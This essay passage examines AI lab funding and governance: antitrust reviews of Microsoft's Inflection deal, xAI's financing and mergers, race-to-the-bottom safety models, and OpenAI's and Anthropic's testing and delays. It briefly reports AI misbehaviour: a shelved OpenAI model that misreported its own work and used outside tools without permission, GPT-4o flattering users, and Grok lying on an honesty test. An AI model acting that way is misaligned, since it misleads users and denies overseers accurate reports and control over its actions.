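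The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, seven weeks after opening the case. It found that Pi put little competitive pressure on other chatbots, that competitors could easily copy its features, and that Inflection was unlikely to become a stronger rival. Jackson (2024) points out in *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger* that the CMA could now investigate similar deals. But the CMA's test concerns competition, so Microsoft did not have to explain what would happen to Inflection's safety practices.

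### The American investigations

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas to Microsoft and Inflection in 2024. It wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed the deal to gain control of Inflection without a review, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Redmond Channel Partner (2024). Microsoft told GeekWire that it was confident it had complied with the HSR Act. Inflection's Ted Shelton denied that Microsoft owned the company and said "Microsoft has no investment in our company". Microsoft told the CMA that it had taken part in Inflection's funding rounds, so this and Shelton's statement can both be right only if Microsoft had given up its shares by the time he spoke.

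The FTC has not announced a result. In February 2026 it was speeding up a broader investigation of Microsoft's cloud and AI business, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It is unclear whether that investigation still includes Inflection.

By then other companies had made similar deals. Amazon hired the founders of the AI startup Adept and licensed its technology, and Nvidia did the same with the chip company Groq. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said his agency was beginning to examine whether such deals were attempts to avoid merger review (Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026)). The following month, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the authorities that the practice appeared to be a tactic to evade scrutiny.

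Even a deal that companies need not report can be illegal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, and NAAG argues that courts can apply it to startups with few or no sales. In 2023, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that companies still developing cancer tests were already competing with one another. The same reasoning could apply to a lab with no revenue. However, it is difficult to prove what a startup would have become without the deal, and NAAG concedes that such deals can also help new technology reach customers. The authorities would find it hard to win a case over Inflection, which the CMA considered a weak competitor.

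Nvidia's deal with Groq may be a clearer test. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid review, Stanciuc reported in September (*The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, 2026). The department opened the investigation soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025, according to *规避反垄断审查？* (许), a Chinese summary of reporting by The New York Times. The department could fine Nvidia but was not expected to undo the deal, and it had not reached a conclusion.

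Two former Groq shareholders have also sued the company's directors and a former officer. They allege that the directors handed Groq's technology and engineers to Nvidia for about $20 billion without a shareholder vote or a proper attempt to get the best price, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. Microsoft had reduced its legal risk in the Inflection deal by paying for the shareholders' waiver.

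## xAI: a lab financed and merged by its founder

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and ran it as chief executive. It went through two mergers in less than a year, and Musk controlled both companies each time. Google, Alphabet and Microsoft, by contrast, each absorbed a lab that other people had controlled.

### Why Musk started another lab

Musk had already failed to buy DeepMind and to take charge of OpenAI. He formed X.AI Corp. on 9 March 2023, according to the Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023). Thirteen days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that Musk signed. It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

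xAI had no model yet, so a pause would not have set it back and would have given it time to catch up. When Musk introduced the company in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He may have meant this and still seen that a pause would help xAI. Altman had used similar reasoning when he wrote to Musk in 2015, but now OpenAI was one of the labs to beat.

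Elon Musk's plan for safety was to build an AI that sought the truth and was as curious as possible. He argued that such an AI would protect people because a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without. This is a weak argument, because a scientist can find an animal fascinating and still experiment on it.

### The funding rounds

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company went public, gives the price of xAI's preferred shares in each funding round. The last column shows what a dollar invested in each round was worth at SpaceX's listing price in June 2026, after xAI's shares became SpaceX shares.

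| Round | Date | Price per share | Value of shares issued | Value of $1 at the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 2023 | $1.00 | $1 billion | $97 |
| Series B | May 2024 | $11.97 | $7 billion | $8.08 |
| Series C | December 2024 | $21.65 | $6 billion | $4.47 |
| Series D | Mid-2025 | $36.56 | $6.4 billion | $2.65 |
| Series E | Late 2025 to January 2026 | $75.46 | $20 billion | $1.28 |

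The Series B investors included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity, Valor Equity Partners, Vy Capital and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, according to Fortune (2024). *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that many of them had also helped Musk buy Twitter, now X, for $44 billion in 2022. They were probably betting on Musk at least as much as on any view of AGI.

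Musk's other companies also put money into xAI. X held a quarter of the series A shares. SpaceX committed $2 billion in July 2025, according to TaxProf Blog (2026). Tesla bought $2 billion of series E shares, which surprised its shareholders when they learned of it in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

xAI's series A shares carried ten votes each, and all later preferred shares carried one. Investors in series B to E supplied about $39 billion, but the much cheaper series A shares had roughly six times as many votes as theirs.

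xAI also borrowed heavily. In June 2025 it took on $5 billion of loans and bonds at about 12 percent interest, which costs roughly $600 million a year. It leases computing equipment from Valor under three contracts worth $20.2 billion over their lives. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, so his firm is an investor in the lab and its landlord, while he helps to oversee the company that now owns it.

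### The merger with X

On 28 March 2025 Musk combined xAI with X under a new holding company. Shareholders received one share in the new company for each xAI share and 2.776 for each X share.

Musk himself announced that the merger valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting X's $12 billion of debt. X's backers had paid about $31 billion of the $44 billion purchase price and borrowed the rest, so they got their money back with a small gain on paper, but received no cash.

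xAI's investors now owned part of a social network and its debts. In return the lab got X's data and users, which it had already been using for Grok. Investors who held similar percentages of both companies had little reason to care about the price, since whatever they lost on one side they gained on the other. Anyone who owned only xAI had more reason to object, but Musk had a majority of the votes in both companies.

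### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and SpaceX gave staff the combined value in a memo, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). An article republished by SpaceX's law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026), called the figures "largely dependent on Musk himself".

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Staff could instead choose $75.46 per share in cash, the series E price. Outside investors had to take SpaceX shares and wait for the listing to sell them.

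The merger valued SpaceX's shares at about $527 each. Two months earlier, according to The Decoder, SpaceX had arranged a sale of existing shares at $421. At that price, each xAI share would have been exchanged for 0.179 of a SpaceX share, so the higher valuation gave xAI's investors a fifth fewer SpaceX shares. If the series E price was fair, the merger terms favored SpaceX's shareholders.

It is hard to say whether the merger valued xAI fairly. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company with little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses, and well-funded rivals. Outside investors had paid the series E price only weeks before the merger, but they may have expected SpaceX to support the lab.

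The merger's legal structure helped xAI's lenders and shareholders. xAI became a SpaceX subsidiary but kept its own debts and legal liabilities, and the merger did not count as a change of control, which would have forced xAI to repay bondholders at once (Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026)). Shareholders could put off paying tax until they sold their new shares. The price of xAI's 12.5 percent bonds rose from 107 cents on the dollar to 113.5, which suggests that lenders thought SpaceX had made the debt safer.

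### A sale without an independent buyer

When Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis wanted a high price, Google wanted a low one, and Facebook's interest helped to show what the lab was worth. A person who controls both companies in a merger can set the price without bargaining against an opposing side. The price he chooses mostly determines how the two groups of outside shareholders divide the combined company.

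SpaceX's old shareholders received 80 percent of the combined company, which Musk valued at $1.25 trillion. If xAI was worth only $125 billion, half of what the deal assumed, the combined company would be worth $1.125 trillion and their share $900 billion. They would therefore have lost $100 billion to xAI's shareholders. Someone who owned 10 percent of each company would have lost nothing. Musk would have gained from a high price for xAI if he owned a larger percentage of xAI than of SpaceX.

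A company that buys an independent business normally records what it acquired at the price it paid. Because Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, SpaceX instead added xAI's assets at their existing book values and recorded no new goodwill, so its accounts don't show the $250 billion as a cost.

Courts can provide some of the scrutiny that an outside buyer would. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, judges often ask whether a deal with a controlling shareholder was fair in both process and price. Musk used Nevada companies for the xAI merger, and SpaceX is a Texas company. According to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' and officers' liability, Nevada generally holds directors personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. A shareholder who could show only that the price was unfair would probably lose in Nevada.

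The blog also argues that Musk avoided many procedures by merging the companies before the listing. A similar deal between public companies would usually involve a committee of independent directors, outside advisers, a shareholder vote and detailed disclosure.

Tesla's shareholders had sued over an earlier deal of this kind, the $2.6 billion purchase of SolarCity, an indebted solar company that Musk chaired and his cousins had founded. They called it a bailout. The court criticised Tesla for failing to shield the negotiations from Musk but found no financial harm, according to JD Supra. The case shows that a deal with a conflict of interest can still be fair, though it took a lawsuit to establish that.

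Musk would face more resistance if he tried to merge SpaceX with Tesla. He owns only about 13 percent of Tesla's shares, or 20 percent if he exercises his options, according to Morningstar's *What happens if Tesla and SpaceX merge?*. Chittum (2026), in *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk*, identifies Tesla's shareholders as the main obstacle.

A sale to an independent buyer also gives a lab one chance to demand safety conditions. Google agreed to DeepMind's founders' demands for a ban on military use and an oversight board, though neither lasted. Nobody at xAI could make such demands of SpaceX without Musk's permission, and he could have waived any conditions afterwards.

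### The stock market listing

SpaceX planned to sell about 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). It listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Adjusted for a five-for-one share split before the listing, the price was 28 percent above the one Musk had used in February. At that price, Tesla's $2 billion investment was worth about $2.56 billion.

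The SpaceX IPO let public investors buy into xAI for the first time, though only as part of a much larger company. The price valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion, including shares that Musk must still earn. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Morningstar, an investment research firm, valued the company at $780 billion. Other investors could decline to buy the shares, but many index funds had to buy them within ten trading days, whatever their managers thought of xAI.

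Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, and Musk posted that the lab was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The 3 June version of SpaceX's IPO filing mentioned neither the departures nor Musk's post, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SOC Investment Group, which had already warned investors about SpaceX's governance, objected to the omissions.

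Morningstar estimated that Musk would hold 49 percent of SpaceX's shares and 84 percent of the votes after the listing. His Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect just over half the board. Removing him as chief executive or chairman also requires a majority of the Class B votes, and he holds more than 90 percent of them. Anthropic's founders have a narrow majority of the general vote, but a trust they do not own elects four of the seven directors, and SpaceX has no comparable arrangement.

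Luke Nosek, a SpaceX director, represented Founders Fund on DeepMind's board and joined Musk's attempt to buy that lab. He counts as independent under Nasdaq's rules. The D&O Diary notes that courts and investors increasingly also consider personal relationships and old loyalties when judging independence.

### xAI's safety practice

Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, the law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. xAI had dropped the status by 9 May 2024 without announcing it (*xAI quietly drops public accountability tag*). It had published none of the expected reports, according to Dailymotion's summary of a CNBC investigation. A year later, Musk's lawyer still called xAI a benefit corporation in a court filing against OpenAI, which Musk was suing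 for abandoning its public purpose.

xAI announced its series B round 17 days after the change, so investors may have asked for it. But Fidelity, which joined that round, also bought shares in Anthropic in 2024, and Anthropic was a public benefit corporation. The status evidently did not put Fidelity off.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other labs promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain which risks a company tests for and when it would hold back a model. xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025. The draft covered only models not yet in development, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It published the final framework on 20 August, more than three months late.

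xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor then working at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That may be true, but outsiders could not examine the results until xAI published a report six weeks after the release.

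The framework contains numerical limits, which some companies avoid. One uses a test called MASK, which measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half the cases, and Grok 4 lied in 43 percent. This limit is easier to check than a vague promise, but it permits a great deal of lying.

The day before Grok 4's release, the version of Grok on X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the instructions around the model, which it removed. The company had begun publishing Grok's standing instructions that May, after an earlier incident, so outsiders could see some of what it told the model to do.

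In early 2026 European authorities were investigating X over accusations that Grok had spread sexualised fake images of real women and children. According to Reuters, X said in January that it had taken steps to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and that it was committed to making the platform safe for everyone. X took these steps after the harm was done, and testing before release might have prevented it.

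xAI's reporting had improved by then. It published a safety report for Grok 4.1 when it released the model in November 2025. Since January 2026, California law has required developers of the most advanced models to publish such information when they release one, so the practice no longer depends only on Musk's goodwill.

xAI built its first large data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, just as quickly as it released models. By its own account it had 100,000 Nvidia processors running after 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. It used gas turbines for power, and in 2025 it had still not installed the pollution controls that it and its energy supplier had promised. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that the site added to the area's existing air pollution, and the civil rights group NAACP accused xAI of breaking the Clean Air Act. xAI said that the turbines complied with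 the law, and the county gave it a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

### Funding, late entry and Musk's preferences

The funding arrangement best explains the mergers and the listing. xAI had interest to pay, and its payments to Valor alone came to $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX had a profitable satellite business and could raise far more from the public than xAI could have alone. An independent xAI with the same bills would probably have had to slow down, find a buyer or accept a large investor's terms.

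Musk's pay also rewards expansion. In March 2026 SpaceX gave him 302 million restricted shares, worth about $41 billion at the listing price, to replace an award from xAI. He earns them as SpaceX's market value rises, up to $6.565 trillion, but only if the company also builds enormous data centres in space, and neither condition concerns safety. But he already owned so much of the company that the award can have added only slightly to his incentive to expand it.

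xAI's late start better explains the rush in Memphis. OpenAI had been working for more than seven years when Musk formed xAI, and competing with it required a lot of computing power quickly. But Safe Superintelligence started 15 months after xAI and has released nothing, so a late start creates this pressure mainly for a lab that wants customers soon.

The safety documents were most likely missing because Musk, who was in a position to insist on them, did not consider them important. Neither money nor lateness explains their absence very well. The final framework was short, and a company that could assemble 100,000 processors in four months could have finished it by May. Publishing Grok 4's test results on the day of release would have taken little effort if xAI had already done the tests. If it had not, the delay is easier to understand but more worrying.

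Musk's control of xAI made that preference decisive. OpenAI's other founders could refuse him in 2017 because he needed their agreement, but xAI's investors had few votes and most of its co-founders eventually left. He could also use that control to hold back a dangerous model, even if every other shareholder wanted to release it.

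## Does the need for funding make labs hurry?

Investors gave xAI tens of billions of dollars, and it still released Grok 4 without a safety report, so plenty of money does not make a lab careful. The more familiar worry is that a shortage of money makes labs careless. According to this argument, a lab that is running out of money has to show investors results to raise more. Releasing a model is the most obvious way to do that, so the lab releases one earlier than it otherwise would and has less time for safety work, such as testing the model and correcting what the tests find.

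### From a short runway to an early release

Few of the seven labs were close to running out of cash when they made their biggest decisions. DeepMind, OpenAI and Inflection were short of money mainly relative to what they wanted to build or what Google could spend. By that standard, a lab pursuing AGI is nearly always short of money, no matter how long its cash would last.

Not all investors need to see a product. Founders Fund was impatient for one from DeepMind, which supports the argument that the need for funding makes labs hurry. But Anthropic raised its first round before it had a product, and Safe Superintelligence has raised billions without releasing anything. Investors don't need a public release if they trust a famous researcher or can inspect the work in private, as Nvidia did.

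Investors' patience also depends on interest rates. Altman and Musk started OpenAI at the end of a long period of rates near zero. Merchant argues that investors had by then grown used to backing companies with grand plans and no profits. Higher rates later made such funding scarcer. Merchant thinks AI companies put their business models together hastily to pay for computing and keep investors content.

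Merchant also describes a case of haste that a shortage of money cannot explain. Google had a head start on the technology behind ChatGPT but did not release a similar chatbot, partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press. When ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022, Google issued an internal "code red" and raced to bring out a competitor. Google was one of the richest companies in the world throughout, and it sped up because it faced new competition.

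Labs that ran short of money mostly looked for a richer owner or partner. DeepMind sold itself to Google, OpenAI turned to Microsoft, and xAI merged into SpaceX. No good public evidence shows that any of the seven labs released a half-tested model to impress investors before a funding round, though such evidence would be hard to find because boards and investors talk in private. The closest case is xAI, which released Grok 4 in mid-2025 while raising money, but it had just borrowed $5 billion and so was not about to run out.

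### Competition, ambition and the wish to lead

People inside the labs usually blame competition for the hurry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the whole field. Sutskever added a supporting comment, although his own lab has no customers to lose to competitors.

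Labs may also hurry out of ambition, since some of the people who run them want AGI early for its own sake, as Thiel did in 2009. Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but also writes, "I feel the urgency personally." He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. The employees' statement suggests that many staff do not want maximum speed, but the evidence is weak because the signatories chose themselves and were asking for a slowdown that would apply to their competitors too.

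A lab may also hurry because it thinks a careful lab must lead. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its existence "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. A lab that believes this has to keep pace with its least careful rival, however much money it has.

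These explanations predict different behavior. If a shortage of money were the main cause, labs should become more careful after a large funding round, and Google should have been careful all along. If competition were the main cause, labs should hurry after rivals' releases, as Google did. A lab that hurries only because it thinks a careful lab must lead should slow down once it is far enough ahead, while a lab driven by ambition would keep hurrying.

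Competition and the need for funding are hard to separate as causes of hurry, because competition makes labs pay for more computing, and investors who finance a new lab also create a new competitor. Funding may therefore affect speed more by adding competitors than through any shortage of cash.

### Why more teams can mean less safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of such a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

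A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Musk's insistence that Larry Page must not control the future of AI would count as high enmity.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ* from the cut. But the team might have won anyway, in which case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The expected loss from this is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete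 safety if that figure is above 1.

If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80 percent. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win without skimping on safety, so it has less to lose by doing so.

Knowledge of rivals' progress can make this worse. When every team knows the others' capability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. If it leads the second team by *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *e* = 1.

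| Teams | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The third row shows the effect of knowledge most clearly. With capabilities spread over a wider range, a small cut in safety is less likely to decide the race, so two teams that don't know the capabilities take every precaution. Once capabilities are public, three times out of four the gap between the teams is less than 1, and the leader then cuts corners to stay ahead. Adding teams also raises the risk in most versions of the model, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. A weak team is then the most tempted to take risks, and it is less likely to win against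 many rivals.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object that the finding about knowledge depends on the extreme assumption that the smallest lead guarantees victory. If luck also matters, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. They also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the risk rises, because teams that are behind cut more corners and each team relies on the others to be careful.

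The percentages are not forecasts, and the model does not include money. But a backer who pays for a new lab increases *n*, as Tallinn may have done with Anthropic. The new lab would then have to make up for joining the race by reducing the risk in some other way, perhaps by making the others less hostile or showing them how to be careful without giving up much.

### When more money raises or lowers the risk

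*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), published by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in catastrophe.

When more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger share of those resources to speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result about the number of teams.

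Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner on average, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, a firm expects to gain more from reaching AGI than it loses through the danger, and extra money lowers the risk. Above that number, a firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good but still races, and extra money raises the risk.

Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, why a firm would enter a race with a negative expected payoff. A catastrophe would harm the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could help explain why the heads of AI companies warn about a technology they are spending billions to build. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that slows every company frees each from having to keep up.

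The same gift can make a firm more careful or less careful, depending on how the firm spends it. Suppose a firm spends $8 billion on speed and $2 billion on safety, and a gift then doubles its budget to $20 billion. If it now spends $15 billion on speed and $5 billion on safety, it will move faster and be more careful. If it spends $19 billion on speed and $1 billion on safety, it will move faster but be less careful. A firm that expects to benefit from AGI may choose the first division to protect that benefit, while a firm that is racing only because others are has less reason to do so.

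Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in being first. Being first has not been that valuable for AI products so far. Anthropic began five years after OpenAI and released its chatbot after ChatGPT, but investors valued each company at more than a trillion dollars in late 2026. AGI may be different if the first system can improve itself faster than anyone else can catch up. Otherwise, both models probably exaggerate the pressure to race.

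The Chicago result also shows that "hurry" can mean either reaching AGI sooner or releasing a model before the work on it is finished. A shortage of money makes a lab slower to reach AGI, because it can afford fewer experiments and less computing, but it may also make the lab release models too early. A lab that is running out of cash could well release this year's model before it is ready and still be late in training next year's.

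### How OpenAI shortened its tests

The clearest accounts of shortened testing concern OpenAI. In May 2024 it released GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT. This was the first big test of the company's new protocol for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers squeezed their evaluations into one week. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three people who spoke anonymously.

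A member of OpenAI's testing team, also anonymous, replied that a week was enough to complete the tests but agreed the timing had been tight. In April he and the company's leaders had decided that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokeswoman said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some audio and visual features for further work. The company promised to allow more time in future.

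The fallback plan makes the episode less alarming, since a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between its launch and its safety rules. But the testers still had to finish by a date that did not depend on the state of the model. They were short of time but evidently not of money, since hundreds of thousands of dollars is very little to a company that Microsoft had promised $13 billion. More money for the team would not have moved the launch.

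OpenAI's testing periods apparently became even shorter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The report drew on eight sources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the report's quote from a current tester, who said "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR, an outside group that tests models for dangerous abilities, also said it had "relatively little time" with OpenAI's o3.

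Former staff also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a "checkpoint", an unfinished version of a model, and then released a later version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder.

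Automation could justify some of the reduction, since a computer can run in hours tests that would take a team of people weeks. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about specialised tests. Testers can train a model further on a subject such as biology and measure how much better it gets, to find out how dangerous it could become if misused. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o.

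OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 but only days testing the later models, when it had much more money. By April 2025 investors valued it at $300 billion. If a lack of money caused haste, the testing periods should have become longer. They became shorter as Google, Meta, xAI and others released competing models, so competition seems a better explanation.

This history does not rule out a more complicated version of the funding argument. As OpenAI raised more money, it also promised its investors more growth, which required products that people liked. On 25 April 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter its users absurdly. One user said it had insisted they were a messenger from God. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that companies have an incentive to make chatbots agreeable, and that OpenAI had cut its safety staff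 in the year before the update. Better testing might have caught the problem, but the brief does not show that the cuts caused it.

### Two delays in 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it carried on with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

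This is hard to reconcile with a simple link between funding and haste. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars and was seeking at least $30 billion from investors that month. If labs release models early to impress investors before a funding round, OpenAI had good reason to do so then. It later reduced its fundraising target, but its heavy losses explain that at least as well as the unreleased model does.

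Shelving the model may have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems. The company could keep selling the predecessor, which behaved better. Businesses are also unlikely to want an agent that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve the model as well as a safety reason. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people. Zeff calls the decision a rare case, which suggests that developers seldom pass even the easier test, or seldom face it.

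Anthropic's delay came two months later and affected training instead of release. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The delay did not follow any incident. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

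The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to a large training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments in the meantime, and other labs have not stopped. The estimate measures only how much later dangerous AI arrives, but six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if it delayed nothing, since a stolen model would help every competitor.

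Another of Anthropic's measures may slow the field more. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this wait in the AI Futures Project's model and found that it postponed superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, postponed it by 126 days. The delay is longer than the wait itself, presumably because the wait applies again to each new model. But researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse, so even the 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months rather than the year or two Amodei had hoped for.

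### Who can afford to wait

Anthropic announced its delay soon after its record stock market listing. Amodei wrote that it had "recently decided" on the delay, which leaves open whether the decision came before or after the listing. The shares had dipped below the offering price of $83 the week before, but rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters figures cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's price is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that shareholders punish a short delay.

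Anthropic could afford to delay a training run by six weeks. It had $70.7 billion of commitments falling due over 12 months, so six weeks' worth is about $8 billion, or roughly 3 percent of the $248 billion it had after the listing. Customers can also use its computers during the delay.

A startup that loses $500,000 a month would lose $750,000 during a six-week delay. That is 7.5 percent of its cash if it has $10 million in the bank, but half if it has only three months of runway left. In the second case, the founders would also have to approach investors while short of cash and with nothing new to show. The lab could still wait if its backers agreed to pay for the delay, but the backers would then be deciding whether it waits.

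A lab can afford to wait if its money will cover its commitments or if it is confident of raising more. In 2025, according to Axios, some analysts suspected that OpenAI might have to borrow and could run short of cash. OpenAI still shelved a model in 2026, probably because its leaders expected investors to keep funding the company. Safe Superintelligence has raised far less than OpenAI, but it can also wait because it has few staff and no customers.

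A lab with wealthy backers can afford a short delay, but their money doesn't make a long one attractive. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models the problem as two firms that each choose when to stop improving their technology for good. A firm that stops still earns money from what it has built, though less if its rival continues. The risk of disaster ends only when both have stopped.

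If each firm in the model sees immediately when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, the race ends after a limited time, though never before a firm with no rival would have stopped. If the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm gains little by stopping first, and both may continue until disaster strikes. Neither firm is short of money in this model, so a race can be dangerous even if every company in it is rich. The model treats stopping as permanent, which makes it a better guide to a long pause than to a delay of six weeks.

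Some critics think a long pause is necessary. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is far too short for America to slow down that long alone. No lab has shown that it could afford a long pause. Anthropic's $248 billion would cover about three and a half years of commitments at the current rate, but its contracts run longer, and customers would probably leave for newer models well before the money ran out.

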